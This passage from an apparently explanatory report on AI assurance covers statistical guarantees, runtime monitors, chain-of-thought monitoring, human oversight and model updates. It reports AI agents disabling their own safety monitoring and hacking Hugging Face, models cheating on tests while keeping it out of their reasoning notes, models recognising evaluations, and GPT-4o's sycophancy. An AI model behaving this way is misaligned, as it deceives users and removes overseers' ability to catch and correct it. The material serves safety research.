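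The algorithm chose among 27 ranges of settings, using records of days on which the patient had tried various doses. It could change the treatment only if the data showed with 95% confidence that low blood sugar would not become more common. Because there were so few candidates, it divided the permitted 5% chance of error among them instead of splitting the data. In 200 trials it never made low blood sugar more common. It sometimes found an improvement after one month of data, and always did after about five.

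With little data, a standard learning algorithm often made low blood sugar more common, even though its training score penalised low blood sugar. It needed about 75 days of data before the chance of this fell to 5%. The penalty affected which options scored well but did not require enough evidence before the algorithm chose one. Thomas and colleagues also tested a requirement that high blood sugar be guaranteed not to increase. None of the 27 options could improve the overall score under that condition, and their algorithm returned "No Solution Found" every time.

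These are good results, but the patients were simulated, and the researchers did not propose using the algorithm as it stood. Returning nothing was also harmless here because the doctor's existing settings stayed in place. Thomas and colleagues acknowledge that the approach may not work where a new decision is unavoidable.

### Whether this amounts to safety

All these methods bound a harm that somebody has defined and measured, on data like the sample, which is a narrower guarantee than "the system is safe". Thomas and colleagues explicitly exclude harms that the user never thought of. For example, a developer could have strictly limited insecure code without covering the violent advice that Betley and colleagues discovered. *Conformal Prediction and Trustworthy AI* (2025) includes a table of AI risks and what conformal prediction can do about each. The entries for systems that pursue the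 wrong objective and for security and privacy are blank.

Harm is particularly difficult to measure in chatbots, because another model usually labels which answers are harmful. If that model catches two-thirds of the harmful answers, a certified limit of 2.2% on detected harm means the true rate could be as high as 3.3%. Very rare harms are even harder to rule out with Hoeffding's inequality than with the 3/n bound, because Hoeffding's inequality requires about 1.5 trillion cases for a margin of one in a million.

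Like ordinary tests, the basic guarantee does not cover attackers who look for inputs that make the system fail, or a model that recognises the calibration cases as tests and behaves differently in use.

Insulin dosing suits these methods much better. Low blood sugar is easy to define, a sensor can measure it the same day, and the records come from the patient whose treatment will change. But a patient who takes up running will respond differently to the same dose. Thomas and colleagues suggest including exercise in further simulations before any clinical use.

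## Automatic monitoring and fallbacks

A guarantee calculated before release can stop holding when conditions change, such as when the insulin patient takes up running, so the change has to be detected. A monitor is a program that watches a system in use and flags or blocks some of its inputs or outputs. A fallback is a simpler, trusted behaviour that takes over when the monitor raises an alarm.

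Checking whether the system's answers are correct would be the most useful form of monitoring. But Naveed, Barnett and colleagues (2025), in *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems*, a review of 136 studies, note that the correct answers are often unavailable while a system is running. Engineers therefore watch for changes in the mix of inputs or answers. If a sepsis model suddenly flags twice as many patients, the model may be malfunctioning, or more patients may have sepsis.

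### Three monitors on a landing aircraft

Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026) compared several monitors on one task in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*. They trained a small network to draw a box around the runway in pictures taken during landing, then tested it on 2,212 computer-generated pictures of 79 runways that were not in its training data. Under a strict standard for how closely the box had to fit the runway, the network was wrong on 20% of the pictures.

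One monitor checked whether conditions were within the intended range, which engineers call the operational design domain. It used the aircraft's position and angle, not the picture. For example, the aircraft had to be between 0.08 and 3 nautical miles from the runway and banked by no more than 10 degrees. Rules this simple are easy to verify. The intended range also required clear daylight, but the monitor could not check this because the data contained no weather information.

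Another monitor looked for unfamiliar pictures. It measured each picture's brightness, colour saturation, amount of detail and number of edges, and flagged the picture if any value was at the extreme end of the training set's range.

The last monitor was designed to detect when the network was likely to be wrong. Dario and colleagues recorded the numbers in the network's final layer whenever it correctly detected a runway in the training data. They sorted these records into groups and noted the highest and lowest values in each. In use, the monitor flagged any detection whose numbers did not fall within any group's limits.

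| Monitor | Errors caught per 1,000 pictures | Errors missed | Correct results rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 202 | 0 |
| Intended range | 46 | 156 | 159 |
| Unfamiliar picture | 41 | 161 | 150 |
| Likely error | 40 | 162 | 66 |
| All three | 97 | 105 | 311 |

Together the monitors caught about half of the errors, but they also needlessly rejected 31% of all pictures. Of the 592 pictures they let through, 105 (18%) were wrong, only slightly below the 20% error rate without the monitors.

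The range monitor rejected 205 pictures in every 1,000 and caught 46 errors, whereas rejecting 205 at random would have caught about 41. The monitor for unfamiliar pictures did no better. The monitor for likely errors was more selective: the system was wrong about 38% of the pictures this monitor rejected. However, a range monitor is meant to keep a system out of conditions it wasn't designed for, even when the system's answers there are right, and Dario and colleagues chose simple monitors to illustrate the idea. They still conclude that monitors of this kind make a system unavailable too often for safety-critical use.

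The results changed when the researchers spoiled the pictures with artificial fog, blur and noise. In the thickest fog the network was wrong on 29% of pictures, and the monitor for unfamiliar pictures caught nearly all of these errors. But it also rejected most of the pictures the network got right, and these rejections made up 67% of all pictures. The monitor for likely errors did badly on spoiled pictures. Under the heaviest noise the network was wrong on 82% of pictures, and this monitor caught only 6% of the errors. Dario and colleagues explain that it depends on the network's internal numbers, so whatever disturbs the network also disturbs the monitor.

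Chatbots and agents allow a more direct check, in which a second model reads an answer or command before it takes effect and judges whether it is harmful. This can catch a harmful answer to an ordinary request, but only if the harm is visible in the output. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), highly destructive actions are usually obvious on their own. Deliberately poor work is much harder to recognise, because it looks like an honest mistake.

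### When unfamiliar inputs cannot be detected

A monitor for unfamiliar inputs normally learns only from familiar ones. Fang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, asked when this can work. They call detection learnable if there is an algorithm whose average error, as the training data grow, approaches the lowest its type of classifier can reach. The algorithm must do this for every combination of familiar and unfamiliar inputs under consideration.

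They proved that no algorithm can do this for all possible combinations. This is easiest to see when familiar and unfamiliar inputs overlap. For example, a blurred picture could show either a runway or a motorway. If motorways never appear in use, the monitor should accept such pictures, but if they appear often, it should reject them. The training set contains only runways, so it is the same in both cases. The algorithm will produce the same monitor for both, and that monitor will be wrong in one of them.

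Detection can be impossible even when familiar and unfamiliar inputs don't overlap. Fang and colleagues show that, for standard fully connected networks, detection in this case is learnable only if the number of possible inputs is finite. A large enough training set will then include every familiar input, and the monitor can flag everything else. The number of possible digital pictures is finite, but too large for anyone to collect every possible picture of a runway.

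Fang and colleagues required one rate of improvement to hold in every situation. In *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, Garov and Chaudhuri (2025) found that several of the negative results become positive under a weaker requirement, which lets the amount of data needed differ from one situation to another. In practice, though, a developer may not know which situation applies, and so may not know when they have enough data.

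These theorems do not rule out every such monitor. Fang and colleagues find that detection is learnable for pictures when the unfamiliar ones differ clearly in both content and style. They advise against expecting one detector to work everywhere. An engineer can build a monitor for fog and test it on foggy pictures, but the test gives little evidence of how the monitor will handle a kind of picture that nobody thought to include.

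### One harmful case in a million

Even an excellent monitor raises mostly false alarms when the harm is rare. Suppose that one case in a million is harmful, and that a monitor catches 99% of harmful cases and wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless ones. In a billion cases, 1,000 are harmful, and the monitor catches 990 of them. It also raises about a million false alarms, so only about one alarm in 1,000 is real.

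In general, if p is the share of harmful cases, c the share of them that the monitor catches and f the share of harmless cases that it flags, the share of alarms that are real is

pc / (pc + (1 − p)f).

When p is tiny, this share depends mainly on the ratio of f to p. For half the alarms to be real, the monitor could flag only about one harmless case in a million, a thousandth of the rate in the example.

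An operator can raise the alert threshold to reduce false alarms, but the monitor will then miss more harmful cases. The table shows this trade-off for the same monitor, assuming the scores of harmless and harmful cases follow two bell curves of equal width.

| Threshold | Harmful cases caught, of 1,000 | Missed | False alarms per billion cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 999 | 1 | 10 million |
| Middle | 990 | 10 | 1 million |
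| High | about 750 | about 250 | 1,000 |

Catching nine more harmful cases means nine million more false alarms. Yet this hypothetical monitor has an AUROC of about 0.9999, far better than the sepsis models and test detectors described earlier.

Whether a million false alarms are acceptable depends on what each one triggers. If a person had to spend a minute reading each alarm, the work would take about 17,000 hours, and the people who answer alarms have limits of their own. An automatic response can take far less work. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) point out in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* that a monitor with many false alarms can still be useful when having the model try again takes few resources. In the example, only one harmless request in 1,000 would need a second attempt.

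Misses are again much harder to count than false alarms. To measure this monitor's catch rate, a developer would first have to find the 1,000 harmful cases among the billion. Developers therefore tend to test monitors on harmful cases they made up, which may be easier to catch than the real ones.

### Fallbacks that come with a proof

The simplex architecture, which the computer scientist Lui Sha and colleagues developed in the 1990s, does not require proving anything about the complicated part of a system. An advanced controller normally runs the machine, and a simple, verified controller is available as a backup. A small switching program checks the state of the machine and hands control to the simple controller while that controller can still keep the machine safe. Sha later gave the Boeing 777 as an example. Its flight computers had a sophisticated new controller and a second one based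 on the older 747.

Consider a learned driving system whose fallback is to brake as hard as possible. A car with speed v and braking deceleration b needs a distance of

v² / (2b)

to stop. At 20 metres per second (72 km/h) with b = 5 metres per second squared, that is 40 metres. If the switching program checks ten times a second, it must also allow for the worst the learned system could do before the next check. If that is accelerating at 5 metres per second squared, the car needs about 44 metres in total. At this speed, the program should therefore apply the brakes whenever a stationary obstacle is less than 45 metres ahead.

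The proof shows that if the car can still stop at one check, the switching rule ensures that it can still stop at the next. This holds however unpredictably the learned system behaves, because the proof covers only the brakes and the switching rule.

Shields apply a similar idea to reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trying actions and receiving rewards. Mohammed Alshiekh and colleagues described them in 2018. A shield uses a model of how each action can change the system's state. It starts with the set of states that obey the safety rule, then repeatedly removes any state in which every available action could lead outside the set, until no such states remain. From each remaining state, at least one action is sure to keep the system inside the set. The shield blocks any action that could lead outside it, or replaces that action with a safe one.

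For example, suppose a 100-litre water tank must not overflow. Its valve adds up to 2 litres a second and must stay open for three seconds once opened. A shield lets the valve open only when the tank holds 94 litres or less, because the valve could add 6 litres before it can be closed. A rule that only prevented the valve from opening when the tank was full would act too late. The shield also works during training, so the program doesn't have to overflow the tank to learn to avoid it.

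Both designs give a guarantee provided that a safe state exists, the fallback can reach it in time, and the model of the world is right.

Stopping is often a safe fallback for a car, but not for an aircraft in flight. If a monitor rejects a runway image just before touchdown, the aircraft still needs another way to find the runway, or enough height and power to climb away. A chatbot can safely refuse most requests, though perhaps not when somebody in danger is asking for help. An agent that stops halfway through moving a company's records may leave them in a worse state than if it had finished. A monitor also has to raise the alarm early enough, since an alarm raised after an agent has sent an email cannot unsend it.

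The model of the world is the easiest condition to overlook. If a wet road halves its braking, the car needs 80 metres to stop instead of 40. A car that starts braking 45 metres from the obstacle will hit it at about 48 km/h, even though the proof contains no mistake. An engineer can make the model more cautious by assuming wet roads all year, but the car will then brake unnecessarily on dry days.

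Chatbots rarely meet this condition because nobody has a model that can calculate which sentences will lead to harm. The only evidence that a filter blocks harmful answers is its measured catch rate, though the filter may look like a shield.

### Reading a model's written reasoning

Many language models now write a chain of thought, working notes in more or less ordinary language, before they answer or act. A monitor, usually another language model, can read these notes for signs of a plan to misbehave. Korbak and colleagues, about forty researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and elsewhere, argued in 2025 that such monitoring was a valuable opportunity that developers could easily lose.

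Their case rests partly on how transformers work. Each piece of text passes through a fixed number of layers, and a result from a late layer can return to an earlier one only as written text. A model working through a long enough series of steps must therefore use its notes as working memory. On easier tasks, models do not need notes but often write them anyway. Models have written "Let's hack" before cheating in tests.

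Notes that look harmless are much weaker evidence. If a task is easy enough to do without notes, the harmful part of the model's reasoning may never appear in them. Even on a hard task, the notes may contain only the harmless part. Korbak and colleagues add that some dangerous actions may need little reasoning at all.

They also describe how developers could lose the ability to monitor a model through its notes. If training penalises suspicious notes, a model may learn to write better-looking notes instead of behaving better. Rewarding brevity can lead it to leave out steps that a monitor needs, and long training that rewards only correct answers can let the notes drift away from readable English. New designs could also let a model carry out long reasoning in its internal numbers, without writing text.

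### Measurements since 2025

*A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model to rate models' reasoning notes for legibility (whether a person can follow them) and coverage (whether they contain all the reasoning needed to reach the answer). The leading models tested scored high on both. The method measures what models write by default, and Emmons and colleagues warn that it does not replace tests of models that try to evade a monitor.

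The ratings can fall quickly. In *Monitorability Is Trainable*, Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026) combined legibility and coverage into one score from 0 to 4. They then trained GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, to write shorter notes. After 200 training steps, its average score on a set of science questions had fallen from 3.79 to 3.48.

A larger change came with GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. OpenAI reported a "substantial decrease" in how much a monitor could learn from the model's notes, compared with those of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra often wrote very short notes or none, and most of the difference disappeared when its notes were longer. Monitors that saw both notes and actions also generally did worse than with Sol, while those that saw only actions did better. Reading the notes still helped considerably.

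OpenAI's score multiplies the share of misbehaviour a monitor catches by the share of good behaviour it lets through. The imaginary monitor with a million false alarms would get 0.99 × 0.999, or 0.989 out of 1. The score is useful for comparing models, but it does not show how many alarms would be real when misbehaviour is rare.

Other measurements in the same document help to explain the decline. The AI Security Institute estimated the models' time horizons on mathematics problems when they could not write notes. By its estimate, GPT-5.6 Sol has a 50% chance of solving a problem that takes a human 3.6 minutes, and Astra has the same chance with one that takes 30.9 minutes, although Astra may have seen some of the problems in training. Astra can therefore do more tasks without writing anything for a monitor to read.

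OpenAI also asked the models to write their notes in a particular style, such as alternating capital and small letters. In notes of 750 to 1,250 tokens, Astra followed the instruction 60.9% of the time and GPT-5.6 Sol 16.1%. A model would probably need this ability to conceal its reasoning deliberately, though the ability is not itself concealment. OpenAI found no sign that Astra can hide long reasoning inside innocent-looking text. The main risk is therefore misbehaviour that takes so little reasoning that the model doesn't need notes, and the institute's result suggests that this category has grown.

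It is still uncertain why the model has greater control over its notes. OpenAI is fairly confident that it did not significantly reward or penalise the notes directly, and says that changes in the model's design do not explain the increase. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) mentions press reports that Astra uses a looped design, which would let it do more reasoning internally, but OpenAI has not categorically confirmed the reports.

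OpenAI released Astra because its tests showed the model was less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to break safety and security restrictions. This argument is reasonable, but it relies more on tests that the model may recognise. Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, found that Astra mentioned being evaluated in 41% of samples at one high reasoning setting, and concluded that low rates of misbehaviour there were not substantial evidence either way. Korbak, who now works at OpenAI, called the trend deeply worrying and said that monitoring the notes "has no good substitute now", as quoted in The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*.

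Davies and Bearman want developers to regularly publish measurements of five conditions. The notes must exist and be necessary for hard tasks, people must be able to read them, they must reflect the real computation, the monitor must catch harmful behaviour, and reading the notes must add something beyond what watching actions shows. By mid-October 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had each published some of these measurements, but none had published all five. Their methods differ too much to compare their results directly. Google DeepMind said that Gemini 4 Argon was harder to monitor than the company's earlier models, though its notes remained legible.

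### Restoring the notes, and keeping the monitor on

Anwar and colleagues tried to reverse the damage with further training. For each prompt, the model writes several sets of notes, each followed by an answer. The reward compares an answer's probability after its own notes with its average probability after all the sets. For example, probabilities of 80% and 40% give a ratio of 2 and a positive reward, while notes that reveal nothing about the answer give a ratio of 1 and a reward of zero. To keep the model from developing a private code, a penalty discourages it from changing what a given set of notes leads to. The training uses no monitor, so the model does not learn to evade a particular one.

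For the model trained to be brief, this recovered 56% of the lost score on the science questions while keeping 80% of the saving in length. A harder experiment started with a small model that had learned to cheat on programming tasks and keep the cheating out of its notes. A monitor reading only the notes caught 1.4% of the cheating and wrongly flagged 2.9% of the other answers. After the extra training, it caught 37.4%, with 3.9% false alarms. Without the penalty, it caught 54.5%, but false alarms rose to 20.1%. These results suggest that developers can repair some of the loss, but the monitor still missed most of the cheating, and nobody has shown that the method works on a model like Astra.

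A monitor must also be running. Davies and Bearman recall that in 2026 OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI has said that its monitor of written reasoning would probably have caught the activity, but the monitor was not on. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), the company now monitors all use of Astra in which the model operates tools, including use by customers.

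In October 2026 OpenAI disclosed that agents running on its models had weakened its internal safety monitoring while carrying out tasks, according to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026). A catch rate measured while a monitor is fully on no longer applies once an agent has weakened the monitor. The agent should therefore have no access to the monitor's settings, and a separate program should raise an alarm if the monitor's reports stop.

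## Human supervisors

A monitor's alarm often goes to a person, and many companies and laws also rely on people to check decisions that raised no alarm. This supervision takes three forms. An approver checks each decision before it takes effect, as a radiologist does when software suggests a diagnosis. A watcher lets the system act and steps in when something goes wrong, like the safety driver in a self-driving test car. A reviewer examines a sample of decisions afterwards, like an official who checks some of last month's benefit claims.

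### What each supervisor needs

| | Approver | Watcher | Reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | Enough for every case | Enough warning to act before the harm | Enough for a large sample |
| Information | The evidence in the case as well as the system's answer | What the system is doing now, and its limits | Records of decisions and their results |
| Skill | Can decide the case alone | Can take over suddenly after hours of inactivity | Can recognise patterns of error |
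| Authority | Can reject the answer | Can stop the system | Can reverse decisions and have the system changed |
| Reason to disagree | No penalty for slower work | No penalty for a needless stop | Independence from the people who run the system |

Human supervisors can easily run out of time. An approver who handles 400 cases in an eight-hour day has an average of 72 seconds for each, and if most of the cases are false alarms, answering them uses up much of the day. A car travelling at 20 metres per second covers 40 metres in the two seconds a watcher might need to look up and brake. A reviewer who checks 1,000 random decisions has a 37% chance of seeing no example of a fault that affects one decision in 1,000, and any harm has already happened by the time of the review.

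Human supervisors can easily overlook a reason to disagree with an algorithm. *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021) mentions agencies whose staff must write a justification and get a manager's approval before they override one. If accepting the algorithm's advice takes one click, a busy person will tend to accept it. *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting* (Kasneci and Kasneci, 2026) recommends that people in high-stakes work justify the decision in their own words, which would make agreeing take some effort too.

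### Whether people improve on the system's answers

Suppose a system gets a share e of cases wrong. An approver corrects a share c of those errors, but also spoils a share f of the right answers. The approver reduces the number of errors only if

ec > (1 − e)f.

The more accurate a system is, the more selective its human supervisor has to be about overriding it. If the system is wrong 20% of the time and the supervisor corrects half of its errors, the supervisor can spoil up to 12.5% of the right answers and still improve accuracy. If the system is wrong only 1% of the time, the limit is about 0.5%.

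Experiments suggest that people often fail this test. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 106 experiments published from 2020 to 2023 that compared people alone, AI alone and the two together. The results are in Hedges' g, the difference between two averages divided by the spread of individual scores. People with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64), but worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI (g = −0.23, with a 95% interval from −0.39 to −0.07). In more than 95% of the systems, the person was an approver, who made the final decision after seeing the AI's output.

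When people were better than the AI at a task, combining the two beat either alone (g = 0.46), but when the AI was better, the combination did worse than the AI alone (g = −0.54). In one set of experiments, an AI detected fake hotel reviews with 73% accuracy and people managed 55%. Together they reached 69%, so people changed four more answers per 100 from right to wrong than from wrong to right. On bird pictures the AI was again 73% accurate, but people scored 81% alone, and together they reached 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task also know better when to trust the machine. The pattern is awkward for supervision, since organisations often adopt a system because it outperforms their staff.

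Those experiments mostly predate generative AI. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) used AI agents to find and read newer experiments and extract 1,955 results from 420 papers. They checked only 30 papers at each stage themselves. People with generative AI again did better than people alone (g = 0.53) but worse than whichever did better alone, the person or the AI (g = −0.35, interval −0.52 to −0.18). Only 171 of the results included a test of the AI alone, so most of this research cannot show whether the person added anything. Combinations did better when people and AI handled different parts of the task, although this comparison does not prove that dividing the task caused the improvement.

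Supervision can make a system safer even if it lowers average accuracy. If one kind of error does 100 times as much harm as a spoiled answer, an approver who catches even a few of those errors can be worth having. This only works if people catch the serious errors, and experiments on automation bias give reason to doubt that they do.

### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation despite evidence against it. The clearest experiment on mammograms, though now fairly old, is by Thomas Dratsch and colleagues (2023). *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026), a review of AI in clinical reasoning, reports that 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on the standard scale of suspicion for cancer, with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first 10 suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

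| Readers | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the best group rated fewer than half of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was wrong. The product did not exist and the researchers chose its error rate, so these figures do not predict how many errors would go uncorrected in a real clinic.

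In a 2025 experiment on other X-rays, *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, participants gave their own diagnosis before they saw the AI's. Their accuracy rose by 13.4 percentage points when the AI was right and fell by 4.8 when it was wrong (9.6 among students). The harm may have been smaller than in Dratsch's experiment because participants had already committed to an answer, though the tasks and readers also differed. At these rates, the advice would improve average accuracy even if it were right only 30% of the time. A hospital's overall results could therefore improve while its staff became worse at the cases where the AI is wrong, which are the ones that need a supervisor.

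Agreement can also give false reassurance. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence* (2026), trainee radiologists reread mammograms after seeing AI output. When they kept the same rating and changed only their confidence, their main reason was that they trusted the AI more than their own first judgement.

### Loss of skill

A supervisor who relies on a system for months may also become worse at the task itself. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) covers 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced software for spotting growths in the bowel. It compares colonoscopies done without the software in the three months before its introduction and the three months after. Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into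 cancer, in 28.4% of 795 examinations before and 22.4% of 648 after, a fall of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

The timing fits a loss of skill, but other things changed too. Poland suspended its bowel-screening programme in January 2022, so the centres took more patients from their waiting lists and did almost twice as many of these examinations as before. The fall remained after adjustment for patients' age and sex. But even with the software, doctors in the later period found adenomas in only 25.3% of examinations, a lower rate than they had achieved without it a few months earlier. This suggests that the patients or the workload had changed in ways the adjustment missed. Budzyń and colleagues interpret their result cautiously and call for randomised trials.

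Later evidence is more reassuring. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after use of similar software. Experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres in 28.3% of examinations before, 26.7% during and 27.2% after. Among inexperienced doctors, the share rose from 31.9% to 39.5% with the software and was 36.3% afterwards, but there was no lasting gain after adjustment for differences between patients. Three of the inexperienced doctors did 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase, and the results do not rule out a modest loss.

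An editorial, *Long-term learning and not deskilling* (2025), describes a three-year study at a single centre that also found no decline, although the research team included developers of the software. Loss of skill is therefore a plausible risk, but the evidence has not established it for colonoscopy. An organisation can check for it by having staff do some cases without the system and tracking their results.

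### The Swedish mammography trial

The best evidence that people and AI can work well together comes from breast screening in Sweden, where two radiologists normally read every mammogram. Between April 2021 and December 2022, researchers randomly assigned about 106,000 women to this double reading or to reading with AI support. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the final results.

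| | With AI support | Two radiologists without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Cancers diagnosed later, within about two years | 82 | 93 |
| Share found at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Women without cancer correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The radiologists also did 44% fewer readings. These are strong results for a randomised trial in ordinary screening, but the fall in later cancers could be due to chance. Screening with AI support found 76 more cancers, and only 11 fewer appeared afterwards, so most of the extra ones would probably not have been noticed within two years. Finding them early may save lives, but some might never have caused harm. Encouragingly, *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reports that most of the extra invasive cancers were small and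 that the least aggressive kind of early growth did not increase.

The arrangement avoided several of the problems described above. The software gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10, and only the riskiest tenth went to two radiologists. A single radiologist read the rest, which would average 1.1 readings per woman instead of two. The actual figure was slightly higher, partly because difficult cases went to a meeting of two radiologists. The radiologists saved time on low-risk cases without rushing the difficult ones.

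Radiologists also examined each picture before switching on the software's marks for suspected cancer, so they could form their own view first, though they already knew the overall risk score. Lång, Josefsson and colleagues explain in *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading* that the software offered marks on only about 30% of examinations, to limit distraction and false alarms. Only radiologists with more than two years' experience could read alone. For the riskiest 1% of examinations, radiologists were to call the woman back unless the alarm was obviously false.

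Partway through the trial, after 80,000 women had joined, the researchers also checked that the AI-supported group's cancer detection rate was above the safety minimum of three per 1,000 women. It was 6.1 per 1,000.

The Swedish trial tested all the features together, so nobody knows how much each contributed. It also had no group that only the AI assessed. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* (2026) summarises another trial, in which AI alone found 98% as many cancers as two radiologists, with an interval from 93% to 104%. Much of the Swedish gain may therefore come from good software. Still, the Swedish trial shows that adding a person to a capable system need not worsen the result or lead the person to approve whatever the system recommends. It used one AI system in one country with mostly experienced radiologists, so other clinics need to check their own results.

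### Green's case against oversight rules

Few systems under human supervision have been tested this way. Green examined 41 laws, guidelines and other documents on government algorithms. Twenty restricted decisions made "solely" by machine, 14 stressed human discretion and seven required "meaningful" human input. Green argues that a token signature can easily satisfy the first kind of rule, and that research gives little support to the other two. People often follow an algorithm's bad advice and override its good advice. Police in London, for example, judged face-recognition matches to be correct three times as often as they were.

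Green's more original argument is that such rules can do harm by making a flawed system acceptable. In 2016 the Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges consider COMPAS, a program that estimates whether a defendant will be arrested again, as long as they used their own discretion. It upheld Eric Loomis's sentence, reasoning that the judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green finds this contradictory, because a score is useful only if it changes some sentences, and then it has to be good enough for that purpose. If the court did not trust the program on its own, a judge's discretion was a weak reason to allow it.

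The rules can also shift blame to people with little power. After a false face-recognition match led to a man's wrongful arrest in Detroit, the police chief blamed a "horrible investigation", although he had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. The officers had made mistakes, but other people had chosen the system. Green wants agencies to explain in writing why an algorithm suits a decision, include evidence that the proposed supervision works, and get public approval before using the algorithm.

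One reply is that these failures result from bad supervision, which organisations can redesign and test. The Swedish trial supports this, and Green accepts that some designs help, such as asking people for their own decision before showing them the algorithm's. But Green doubts that design or training can fully solve the problem, because it can be harder to check a system that outperforms you than to do the original task. The two positions are compatible in practice if the organisation must show that the supervision works before relying on it.

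### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

Article 14 of the European Union's 2024 AI Act requires developers to build high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The law classes many systems used in hiring and medicine as high-risk. As far as appropriate, supervisors must be able to understand the system's abilities and limits, notice malfunctions, remain aware of automation bias, interpret the output, override it and stop the system.

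The article has a stricter rule for systems that identify people at a distance, for example by their faces. Two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. EU or national law can waive this requirement for purposes such as policing and border control where it would be disproportionate. A second person adds less protection if both people tend to trust the system's output.

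Article 14 is more demanding than a ban on "solely" automated decisions, and it covers information, skill and authority fairly well. It does not expressly require enough time for each case or protect supervisors who disagree. Awareness of automation bias is also a weak safeguard, since research that Green cites found that it persists after training and explicit instructions to verify. Most importantly, Article 14 requires "effective" oversight without setting a minimum share of errors that supervisors must catch.

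An organisation can measure that share by adding cases with known errors to the normal work, much as airports project images of fake weapons onto scans of real bags. If a supervisor catches 60 of 100 planted errors, the true catch rate for errors of that kind is probably between 50% and 70%. The organisation should also count how many correct answers the supervisor overrides, and repeat the test under the usual workload, because a catch rate measured on a quiet morning may not hold at the end of a shift.

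Planted errors, like the made-up cases used to test monitors, may be easier to catch than real ones. Testers can easily plant a wrong diagnosis when a biopsy has established the right one. But when an AI has written a long program or a scientific argument, they may be unable to produce the subtle errors that matter most, and the supervisor's score will then be too high.

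## Controlling changes to systems that keep learning

On 23 March 2016, Microsoft released Tay, an experimental Twitter chatbot designed to sound like a young American woman and to learn from the people who wrote to it. Within hours it was repeating users' racist posts and then producing its own, according to eWeek's *Microsoft 'Deeply Sorry' for Tay's Twitter Rants*. Microsoft blamed a coordinated effort by some users and shut Tay down. The company's head of research, Peter Lee, apologised on 25 March, as Vanian (2016) reported in *Microsoft Says It’s Deeply Sorry For Its Offensive Chat Bot*.

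Tay kept learning after its launch, so users could make any tests Microsoft had run beforehand out of date the same day. Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Position: Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model capability gains*, warn that a safe language model that kept learning could become unsafe in the same way if malicious users fed it bad data. It could also lose its safety training by accident, because networks that learn a new task often get worse at old ones. These risks are why most current language models are frozen.

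Developers often replace frozen models, and each replacement has new weights. Betley and colleagues changed how a model answered questions unrelated to programming by training it on only 6,000 coding examples. So test results for the old version are a reason to expect similar behaviour from the new one, but they don't guarantee it.

### The update that made GPT-4o flatter its users

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and the new version was sycophantic. It flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how this version got through the company's checks.

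Automatic tests of mathematics, coding and chat gave generally good results. The safety tests that could block a release mostly looked for direct harm by malicious users, and a model can flatter users without causing such harm. OpenAI also ran an A/B test, which compared the reactions of a small group of users who received the new version with those of other users. The small group seemed to like it. Experienced staff also spent time talking to the model. Some said that its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but they were more worried about tone and style, and nobody explicitly reported sycophancy. OpenAI's written rules for its models discourage sycophancy, but no test in the release process measured it.

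OpenAI had to weigh good metrics against the unease of a few testers. It released the update and later described that decision as "the wrong call".

The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial when tested alone. One was a new training reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened the main reward, which had limited sycophancy. The A/B test also used thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. If people tend to rate flattery highly, training on their ratings makes the model flatter them more, and the model then scores better on a test that uses the same kind of ratings.

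The release began on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday. By Sunday, user feedback and internal data had made the problem clear. Late that night, OpenAI quickly reduced the problem by changing the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives with every conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours because engineers wanted to avoid causing new faults.

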